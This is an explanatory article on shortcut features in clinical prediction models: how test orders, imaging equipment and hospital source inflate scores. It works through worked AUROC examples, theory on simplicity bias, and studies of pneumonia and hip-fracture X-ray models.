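# Shortcut features and clinician behavior in clinical prediction models

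## What a clinical prediction model can learn besides the patient's illness

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a particular disease. Some models are short formulas based on age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values. Others are neural networks that process an X-ray or a whole hospital record. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who may soon deteriorate, or to help a surgeon choose between operations.

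Developers build most clinical prediction models from data that hospitals collected while treating patients. These data contain information about the *patient state*, meaning the patient's actual physiological condition, whether or not anyone has measured or recorded it. They also contain *care-process signals*, meaning information about what doctors, nurses and hospitals did, such as which test they ordered and at what hour, or which tube they left in the chest. Care-process signals often predict outcomes well because clinicians tend to act on patients who are in trouble.

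A model can predict well without detecting illness. A *shortcut feature* is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and that may stop predicting the outcome when circumstances change. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes shortcut learning similarly, as reliance on an accessible cue that fails when the cue is removed or reversed, or when the model is moved elsewhere. Many care-process signals can act as shortcut features, but whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for.

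### One patient, one day

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. An infection is starting in her abdomen.

| Time | What happens | When the record contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | Her pulse and breathing quicken | Never, since nobody measures them |
| 08:20 | A nurse finds her drowsy, takes an extra set of vital signs and withholds a blood-pressure tablet | 10:13, when the nurse types it in and gives 08:20 as the time |
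| 10:40 | A doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures | 10:40 |
| 11:05 | The nurse draws the blood | Lactate result at 11:50, culture result the next afternoon |
| 12:15 | Antibiotics start | 12:15 |
| Day 9 | She goes home | A coder enters the diagnosis of sepsis on day 12 |

(Lactate is a substance that tends to rise when the circulation fails; a blood culture grows any bacteria in the sample; sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection.)

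The delay between 08:20 and 10:13 is an example from Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), whose *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* is a tutorial on turning hospital data into prediction models. They also point out that a positive culture describes the patient at the time of the blood draw, but often reaches the laboratory system more than a day later. If a researcher files the result under the draw time, the model gets it a day before it was available. They recommend dating an input by when it became available, and using the collection time only to work out when the outcome occurred.

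Some relevant information never reaches the model. Nurses and doctors don't record everything they know, and a laboratory value exists only if someone ordered the test. Even a prompt test can lag behind the patient's condition. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that in acute kidney injury, blood creatinine may lag the loss of kidney function by hours or days.

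The nurse's records from that morning are easy to overlook because they contain no diagnosis, only unscheduled vital signs and a tablet not given. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund et al., 2021) describes a warning model called CONCERN that uses this kind of record. It tracks how often nurses enter vital signs and comments, whether they do so at unusual times, and what their notes say. The counts ignore the measured values. This is an example of *informative presence*, in which the fact that somebody took a measurement predicts outcomes, apart from what the measurement showed.

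Traces of clinician behavior in the chart can carry real information about the patient's state. Nurses told Rossetti and colleagues that they typically comment on oxygen saturation when they are still adjusting the oxygen supply to keep the reading normal. The comment is then a reason for concern even though the recorded number looks normal. But a model that uses the comment is relying on a problem the nurse has already noticed.

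Nobody records the moment when a clinician first becomes worried, so researchers use a *recognition proxy*, a recorded event that stands in for that moment, such as the first order for a culture, lactate or antibiotics. Here the proxy would be the order at 10:40. An alert at 10:20, prompted by what the nurse typed at 10:13, would come twenty minutes before the proxy but two hours after the nurse became worried. The proxy can also occur when no clinician is worried, because clinicians on some wards order lactate by protocol.

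### From record to model

To train a model, a developer takes the records of past patients and chooses a *prediction time* for each, when the model would have made its prediction. The inputs are the data in the patient's record by that time. The *label* is the outcome to predict, usually a yes or no, such as whether sepsis began within the next 24 hours. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted probabilities are as close as possible, on average, to the labels. This procedure does not distinguish a sign of illness, such as falling blood pressure, from a clinician's action, such as ordering a culture, if both are correlated with the label.

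The developer must also decide which part of each hospital stay to use. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes the common mistake of cutting septic patients' records at the onset of sepsis but keeping everyone else's until discharge. The model can then learn to use events that cluster near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, as signs that a patient does not have sepsis.

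Image models learn in the same way, but from X-rays instead of patient records. Collections run to tens of thousands of images, so developers often use language-processing software to extract the labels from radiologists' written reports. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this for one of the three hospital systems in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Such labels reflect what a radiologist wrote, which is usually close to the truth, rather than the disease itself. Zech and colleagues divided the patients from their two largest collections into a training group, a smaller group for tuning the settings and a test group not used in training, and kept all images of one patient in the same group.

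Once a hospital installs a model, the software makes predictions on a timer or after an event such as a new laboratory result, and shows the output as an alert or a flag in the chart. If new results trigger the predictions, their timing depends on clinicians' decisions to test. Hundreds of US hospitals have used one commercial system that produces such warnings, the Epic Sepsis Model. Its first version (2018) is called ESM v1 and its second (2022) is called ESM v2.

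### How to read the scores

The most common measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

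The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by predicted risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, observe that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change it, although even patients at high risk would then appear safe. They also argue that no particular AUROC makes a model useful, since the measure doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes.

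To send alerts, a hospital has to choose a threshold for the predicted risk. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted outcome, which is the accuracy a nurse answering the alerts sees. PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980, so the PPV is 16/114, or 14%. If 200 of the 1,000 will develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a PPV of 67%.

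A low PPV may be acceptable. Van Calster and colleagues explain that acting at a predicted risk of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true one, which is sensible if missing a case is nine times worse than acting needlessly. But none of these measures accounts for what the staff already knew. If an evaluation includes predictions made after 12:15, a model can do better on every measure by raising its score when the antibiotics start.

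### Four problems that papers run together

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a good score on hospital records can mislead. The surgical patient supplies a case of each.

Suppose a model predicts at 09:00 whether a patient will die in hospital, but its inputs include a sepsis code recorded later, on day 12 of her stay. This is *future-information leakage*, the use of information that did not yet exist, or was not yet visible, at the moment of prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff can revise diagnosis codes throughout a stay and finalize them only after discharge. Other leaks are harder to spot. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its model, which uses data from the first 48 hours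 of intensive care to predict death, had the total length of the stay among its inputs. Developers can prevent leakage by reconstructing what was visible at the prediction time and discarding the rest, which is laborious but clear in principle. Ramadan and colleagues advise going by the time at which the record system stored each item.

If the prediction is instead made at 11:00, the culture order has been in the record for twenty minutes, so the model can use it without violating any timing rule. But the order reflects a doctor's suspicion. An alert based on it may be right about the infection and still be useless as a warning, because the doctor who receives the alert placed the order. Yang and colleagues stress that checking timestamps cannot resolve this problem. The order is a valid input at 11:00, but it cannot be relied on to be available at 09:00, when a warning would have helped.

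Clinicians' actions can also enter through the label. Researchers who must date the onset of sepsis in thousands of records often rely partly on culture orders and antibiotics, as in common versions of the Sepsis-3 definition. If a second woman had the same infection but her doctor missed it, she would count as free of sepsis, and a model that correctly gave her a high score would be marked wrong. When local habits shape a label this way, *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends that authors publish the code that defines it and repeat the analysis with definitions that leave antibiotics out. Such labels can still be legitimate. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, discuss models that deliberately predict "death, heart attack or a procedure to reopen the arteries" as one outcome. Their predictions hold only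 where doctors decide on the procedure much as they did in the original data.

Finally, treatment changes the outcome. The patient receives antibiotics at 12:15 and recovers, so she enters the training data as someone with a racing pulse and a good result. A model trained on many such patients learns the risk of people whom doctors treat. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, use that title phrase for treatment that begins after the prediction but before the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a calculator of ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins and ignored any statins that they began later. If T is the time of the event, X the patient's characteristics at the start and t the ten-year limit, the calculator estimates

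P(T ≤ t | X),

the risk under usual care, statins included. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins needs something else:

P(T* ≤ t | X),

where T* is the time at which the event would occur if the patient never took them. If statins work, the usual-care figure is lower, and a doctor who mistakes it for the untreated risk may withhold a drug that the patient needs. An estimate of what would happen if a specified treatment were given or withheld is a *prediction under a stated treatment*, or counterfactual prediction. An ordinary outcome model assumes instead, as *From algorithms to action* puts it, that doctors will keep making the treatment decisions that they always made.

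The term *label leakage* blurs several of these distinctions. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) defines it as contamination of a model's inputs with outcome information, and warns that a "no time machine" rule is not enough to prevent it. Ramadan and colleagues are concerned with leakage of future information. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) instead gives the example of a model that uses no future information but predicts death whenever staff have switched off the ventilator in the past hour, commonly because the patient and family have decided to end treatment. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* likewise counts the start of antibiotics as a possible leak even when it precedes the label. That seems right for a model meant to warn before anyone suspects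 sepsis, but wrong for one meant to rank patients already under treatment.

### Traces of care in images

An X-ray shows the patient's body, but it also reflects how and where staff took the image. For patients who can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front. For those too ill to leave their beds, staff tend to use a portable machine and a front-to-back beam. The patient's position therefore predicts illness even without an examination of the lungs, and the ward may too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other cues that researchers have linked to shortcuts, including the hospital, the scanner's manufacturer, the letters that mark left and right, and surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin.

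*Source Matters* (2024) sorts such cues into characteristics of the patient, such as sex, and characteristics of the environment. It divides the environmental cues into external items, such as a tag in the corner, and effects of the imaging itself, such as noise. The categories overlap in practice. In a Spanish collection that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used for *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, images from one manufacturer's machines also carry an "R" marker, so a model could identify the machine from its noise or from the letter.

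Medical devices visible in images are the closest counterpart of the culture order. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that detects drains will do well on treated patients but may miss the untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis. If nobody has labeled which images contain drains, good average performance can conceal this failure, a problem called *hidden stratification*. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) makes the same point about pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are clues that a doctor already thought the patient was sick.

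Not every such cue is contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *MedQA-MM* that a chest tube may be the finding that an exam-style question on a medical image is about. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cautions that a model's diagnoses may not rely on the scanner or hospital, even when these can be recovered from its internal representation. Removing that information can also do harm, since scanner and protocol may correlate with disease severity.

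### Retrospective, external and prospective evaluation

In a retrospective evaluation, researchers run a model on existing records. In a prospective evaluation, they fix the model in advance and follow new patients as they receive care. An internal evaluation uses other patients from the same source as the training data, while an external evaluation uses patients from a different place, period or setting.

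Prospective work often begins in *silent mode*, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. Yang and colleagues want alerts compared with recognition proxies in this mode, because a visible alert can change when staff recognize and treat the illness. Silent mode cannot show whether alerts help patients, because that requires comparing care with and without them. A model that succeeds at a second hospital may still rely on a shortcut if doctors there order the same tests at the same point in the illness.

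## Why training favors traces of care over signs of disease

Developers fit most clinical prediction models by *empirical risk minimization*. Among all the functions f that a model can represent, the training algorithm searches for the one with the lowest average penalty on past patients:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Here n is the number of patients, xᵢ is the inputs for patient i, yᵢ is that patient's label (1 or 0), and ℓ is the *loss*, the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. The usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A predicted sepsis risk of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 if sepsis follows and 2.30 if it doesn't.

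The formula has no term for where an input came from, so training rewards any input that lowers the average loss.

### The order and the pulse

A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows why traces of care do so well by this standard. Arrows run from the patient's state to the outcome, the recorded vital signs, and the clinician's suspicion. Another arrow runs from the suspicion to the order for a blood culture. No arrow runs from the order to the outcome, because drawing blood neither causes nor cures sepsis. The order and the outcome are correlated because the patient's state affects both. But the order also has other causes, such as a ward protocol or a shortage of nurses, and when those change, the correlation can change even if the patients are just as sick as before.

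A doctor's order can still predict better than any vital sign in the record. The doctor knows the pulse and blood pressure, but has also seen the color of the patient's skin, heard her confused answers and noticed how she looked the day before. Nobody writes down much of this, but the doctor uses all of it to judge whether to suspect a disease and place the order.

In an invented ward of 1,000 patients, 50 will meet the criteria for sepsis. By the time the model runs, doctors have ordered a blood culture for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. The order alone has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 40/135, or about 30%. With a yes-or-no input, many pairs of patients tie, and a tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.85. A raised pulse is a weaker clue, present in 30 of the 50 and in 285 of the 950.

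| Input | With sepsis (of 50) | Without sepsis (of 950) | AUROC | Lowest average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 | 0.199 |
| Raised pulse | 30 | 285 | 0.65 | 0.189 |
| Culture order | 40 | 95 | 0.85 | 0.137 |

The order lowers the loss almost seven times as much as the pulse does, so a training algorithm that works well will use it.

If the order-based model runs at dawn, before anyone has ordered a culture, its input is zero for all 1,000 patients. Every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model also gives every patient the risk it learned for patients without an order, 10/865 or 1.2%, although 5% of them will develop sepsis. This estimate is too low because a zero in the training data often meant that a doctor had seen no reason for a culture, whereas at dawn no doctor has yet assessed the patient.

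Studies of real doctors suggest that the invented figures are plausible. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked emergency physicians in Basel to rate the likelihood of a bacterial infection after a short look at the patient and before any blood results. All 444 patients had signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. The true diagnosis came from microbiological tests or from experts who did not see the ratings. The physicians' first impression had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.65 for NEWS, a score built mainly from vital signs. The study admitted only patients with a NEWS of 2 or more, which probably lowered the score's AUROC by narrowing its range.

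Antibiotic prescriptions closely followed the physicians' suspicions. Within a day, 226 of the 252 patients with a bacterial infection received antibiotics, compared with 49 of the other 192. As a yes-or-no predictor of bacterial infection, these prescriptions would have an AUROC of about 0.82, although the doctors could also use blood results by then.

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) reports a similar gap across 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients. Fifteen minutes after arrival, physicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90 for sepsis, compared with 0.84 for a regression model fitted to the clinical data and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores. The label was a discharge diagnosis of sepsis, which clinicians make, so the 0.90 may partly reflect agreement among doctors.

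A test order conveys only part of a doctor's impression of a patient, but that can be enough to make a useful prediction. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department*, trained a model only on which laboratory tests doctors in Seoul had ordered for feverish patients. Its AUROC for death or admission to intensive care was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for an early warning score that nurses can work out at the bedside. Adding the test results raised the model's AUROC to 0.88. The comparison with the warning score slightly favors the model, because the researchers fitted it to this hospital's patients, whereas the score is a fixed general formula. Still, the most informative orders were for troponin and two forms of creatine kinase, tests that doctors use when they suspect heart damage.

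### When a sign of disease would do just as well

Training favors the culture order over the pulse on the invented ward because the order predicts better. Models also learn shortcuts when a sign of disease predicts equally well, or even perfectly. The formula alone cannot explain this, because many different functions then have the same loss.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions. Shape and position predicted the label equally well in the training pictures, so nothing in them showed that shape was the intended answer. Geirhos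 and colleagues explain that such shortcuts arise when an unintended feature predicts the label and training favors whatever is easy to learn. The log loss strengthens this tendency because it changes the network little once a simple predictor works.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define an easy feature as a simple one, and measure simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to use the feature as well as possible. The simplest feature separates the classes at a single cut-off. If the classes alternate in bands along the feature's scale, the boundary needs more pieces. They prove that when one type of network with a single hidden layer is trained on data with one feature of each sort, both perfectly predictive, it puts nearly all its weight on the feature with the single cut-off.

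Their best-known experiment used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half and a car or truck in the lower half. Every 0 was above a car and every 1 was above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not affect the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits made their predictions worthless. Yet one of these networks could distinguish cars from trucks with 95% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

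Another test is more worrying for medicine because the simple feature was the worse one. It allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features allowed 100%. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and stayed at about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed it. Neither averaging several networks nor *adversarial training*, which adds deliberately perturbed examples, fixed the problem on these datasets.

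A culture order is as simple as an input can be by this definition, because its value is either yes or no. A pulse that climbs for six hours while blood pressure drifts below the patient's usual level is much more complex. This comparison is only an analogy, because Shah and colleagues used no hospital records. Later work has also narrowed their result. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and vehicles, concentrates on the top-ranked components of the trained networks, and finds that the networks generally do respond to the vehicles.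 The bias seems real but less absolute than the original experiment suggested.

### How later work explains the preference

Features can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label from its *availability*, or how easily a model can extract it. The study used generated data in which a core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and a larger-scale shortcut agreed less often. When the shortcut was 64 times larger and agreed 85% of the time, networks relied on it too heavily, and deeper networks did so more. Giving the shortcut object more pixels had a similar effect in image experiments. Linear models showed little bias.

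Even linear models can rely on shortcuts. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples. The inputs were one feature that completely determined the label, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger than the first feature, and 298 columns of noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for the training examples where that worked and memorized the noise in the rest.

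Puli and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's tendency toward the *max-margin* solution, the smallest set of weights that classifies every training example correctly by at least a set margin. Loss functions that encourage equal margins reduced the reliance on shortcuts in their tests. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the preference persists when they control the margin, so it must have other causes too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that updating a network on small random batches favors correct features, while updating it on all the data at once favors shortcuts. However, small batches can't be relied on to prevent shortcuts, because Shah and colleagues tried various batch sizes and their networks still used the 95% feature.

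For clinical models, the exact mechanism probably matters less than whether the shortcut adds information, a distinction Puli and colleagues draw. If a stable feature already determines the label, reliance on a shortcut is a defect of training. When the shortcut adds information, even the best possible predictor for the training data uses it. Hospital records mostly fit the second case. Nothing in a chart at 11:00 determines whether the patient will have sepsis tomorrow, and the culture order adds to the rest of the chart, so a better training algorithm would produce a model that uses the order more effectively, not one that relies on it less. Simplicity bias is a more plausible explanation for shortcuts in X-ray models, since the lungs themselves may be enough for a diagnosis.

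The same distinction limits what a larger dataset can do. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as data compression. A model takes L bits to describe, and its errors cost D extra bits per patient, so with N patients the total is

L + N × D.

A shortcut model has a small L. If a model based on signs of disease takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per patient, its total description is shorter above 200,000 patients. In experiments with colored digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features much as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that, given enough data, a network can switch to complicated signatures of each environment, which improve its predictions there but fail elsewhere. If the shortcut also has the smaller D, as the culture order does on the invented ward, no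 amount of similar data will displace it.

### Valid inputs, late alerts

Yang and colleagues turn the argument about orders into formal propositions. They write W for the target (1 if the patient has the condition), B for the clinician's concern, A for a recorded action such as an order, and V for all the model's other inputs. Every input exists when the model runs, so there is no future-information leakage. Their main assumption is

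A ⊥ W | (B, V),

meaning that for anyone who knows the clinician's concern and the other inputs, the action carries no further information about the target. It follows that

P(A=1 | W=1, V) − P(A=1 | W=0, V) = (q₁ − q₀)(b₁ − b₀),

where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of an order with and without concern, and b₁ and b₀ are the probabilities of concern in patients with and without the condition. An order is informative if doctors worry more about the right patients and order more when they worry. On the invented ward the difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

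Yang and colleagues then prove that adding A lowers the best achievable log loss by exactly the information that A carries about W beyond V. On the ward, with no other inputs, that is 0.199 − 0.137 = 0.062. Any model whose loss is within less than 0.062 of the optimum must therefore use the order. If S is the model's output, they also show that

I(W; S | V, B) = 0 and I(W; S | V) ≤ I(W; B | V),

where I measures information about the target. Somebody who knew both V and the clinician's concern would learn nothing more from the output. Whatever the output adds to V, the concern itself would have added at least as much.

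The step from information to timing rests on a simple identity. Let t_AI be the time of the alert, t_r the recognition proxy and t_E the recorded event:

t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r).

Suppose that the surgical patient, whose doctor ordered cultures at 10:40, meets the sepsis criteria at 17:00. An alert at 11:00 comes six hours before the event but 20 minutes after the order. Its lead time comes from the doctor, who acted on a suspicion six hours and 20 minutes before the event. Yang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a clinician's concern at time 1 is always right, an order records it, and the model uses the order at time 2. The AUROC is 1 and the alert can precede the event by any length of time, but it always comes after the clinician's concern.

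One coherent counterexample is enough to show that a high AUROC and a long lead time do not establish that a model gives early warning. The example assumes a perfect clinician only for convenience, since the culture order supports the same conclusion with an AUROC of 0.85. The example does not show how often real models behave this way. A model that also uses vital signs, or a nurse's unscheduled measurements, may well raise an alert before the order.

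The result that the output adds no information is easy to overinterpret because it assumes a reader who has already extracted everything in V. By that standard, a model that used only vital signs would also add nothing, since V contains them. But a busy doctor who has overlooked a falling blood pressure could still learn something from the output.

The main assumption also fails if a ward protocol triggers an order because of a sign that is in neither V nor the doctor's mind, since the order then carries information that neither contains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that such a protocol and a worried doctor can produce identical records, so one cannot tell from the data alone which prompted the order. They add that the assumption needs separate checking when the action changes the outcome, as treatment does. Lee and colleagues note that physicians treating the same emergency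 patient may not know one another's intentions. A model that combines their orders could therefore give each physician new information, and the assumption rules this out only if B includes what all of them think.

Another proposition concerns a single model used by different clinicians. In Yang and colleagues' example, half the patients have the condition, and doctors order a test exactly when they are concerned. One group of doctors is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two groups predicts a risk of 75% after an order and 25% without one. Its average squared error is 0.11 with the better group and 0.26 with the worse, slightly higher than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for every patient. Both groups order the test for half of their patients, so a hospital that monitored only the rate of ordering would notice no difference between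 the groups.

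## X-ray models tested at other hospitals and on matched patients

Three studies published between 2018 and 2021 made shortcuts in X-ray models widely known. Using existing images, the researchers either tested a model on images from a source not used in training or compared patients who had received similar care.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of their study mentioned earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network on frontal chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.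 One reason was that most of Mount Sinai's images were portable X-rays of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Another was that the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
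|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The bottom row is odd because the model trained on both hospitals had a higher AUROC on their combined test images (0.931) than on either hospital's images alone (0.733 and 0.805).

This happens because the AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. When both patients come from the same hospital, recognizing the hospital cannot help a model rank them. Pooling adds pairs from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without it, so most pairs in the pooled data combine a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. The shares below are calculated from the number of images in the two full collections.

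| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs | How often the hospital alone gives the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | Always |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | Half the time |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | Half the time |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | Never |

A model that recognizes the hospital and ignores the lungs therefore has an AUROC of 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues scored exactly such a model on their test images and got 0.861. Now suppose that a model puts every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranks the patients within each hospital as well as the pooled model did. Its AUROC is

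0.73 + (0.18 × 0.805) + (0.07 × 0.733) ≈ 0.93,

which is almost exactly what the pooled model scored. The pooled model was also hardly better at Mount Sinai than the model trained there alone, and slightly worse at the NIH. The jump to 0.931 probably owes very little to a better reading of the lungs.

This arithmetic does not prove that the network sorted images by hospital, since Mount Sinai's inpatients may have looked sicker, but the images did contain enough information to do so. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but it did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

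The problem can also arise within one hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine predicted disease.

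Zech and colleagues drew new cohorts of 20,000 patients to isolate the effect of prevalence. Half of each cohort came from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. When the imbalance was reversed, the pooled AUROC was 0.849 and the Indiana AUROC was 0.683. The pooled AUROC rose whichever hospital had more disease, so sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai cannot fully explain the increase.

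The inflation of the pooled score is well established. It is less certain that pooling harmed performance in Indiana, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the models' confidence intervals overlap. In the original data, the pooled model had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana. Its AUROC seems to have fallen from 0.931 to 0.815 because it lost that inflation, not because training on two hospitals made it worse at finding pneumonia.

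In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested for that harm on a larger scale. Using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, they compared models trained on one hospital with models trained on two. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test always included patients from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected from a hospital shortcut. Equalizing disease prevalence at the two hospitals helped in 45 of the 47 cases, but the two-hospital model beat the one-hospital model in only 33 of those. Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold as well as on how well the model ranks patients,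 so some of these losses may come from badly placed thresholds.

Networks can often identify where an X-ray came from even after most of the image is removed. Compton and colleagues trained a network on only the central 8 × 8 pixels, and it identified the correct one of four collections 73% of the time. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and nearby vessels, and accuracy was still 99%. With only white outlines of the organs and bones, it was 89%. The outlines contain no brightness or scanner noise, so this result may reflect differences in the patients' bodies or posture. These results don't prove that diagnostic models use information about the source hospital, but Compton and colleagues came closer to showing this when they found that models trained only to detect disease also separated images by hospital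 in their internal representations, including images from hospitals absent from their training data.

### Hip fractures and the circumstances of the X-ray

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, stayed within one hospital system and looked at the care process in more detail. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which had a fracture label. They trained models to predict fracture, five patient traits and fourteen facts about the care process from the image. The AUROC was 1.00 for the model of the scanner, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture.

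So the X-ray contained about as much information about the doctor's urgency as about the bone. Information about the care process alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the X-ray did, and adding the X-ray brought no improvement. Badgeley and colleagues used only facts known by the time staff took the X-ray, so this was not leakage of future information.

They then tested the same image model on different selections of patients. Every test set contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without. In the matched sets, the researchers paired each fracture X-ray with the fracture-free X-ray most similar on the matched variables, so that those variables no longer predicted fracture.

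| How the researchers chose X-rays without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, order priority and other care-process variables | 0.52 |

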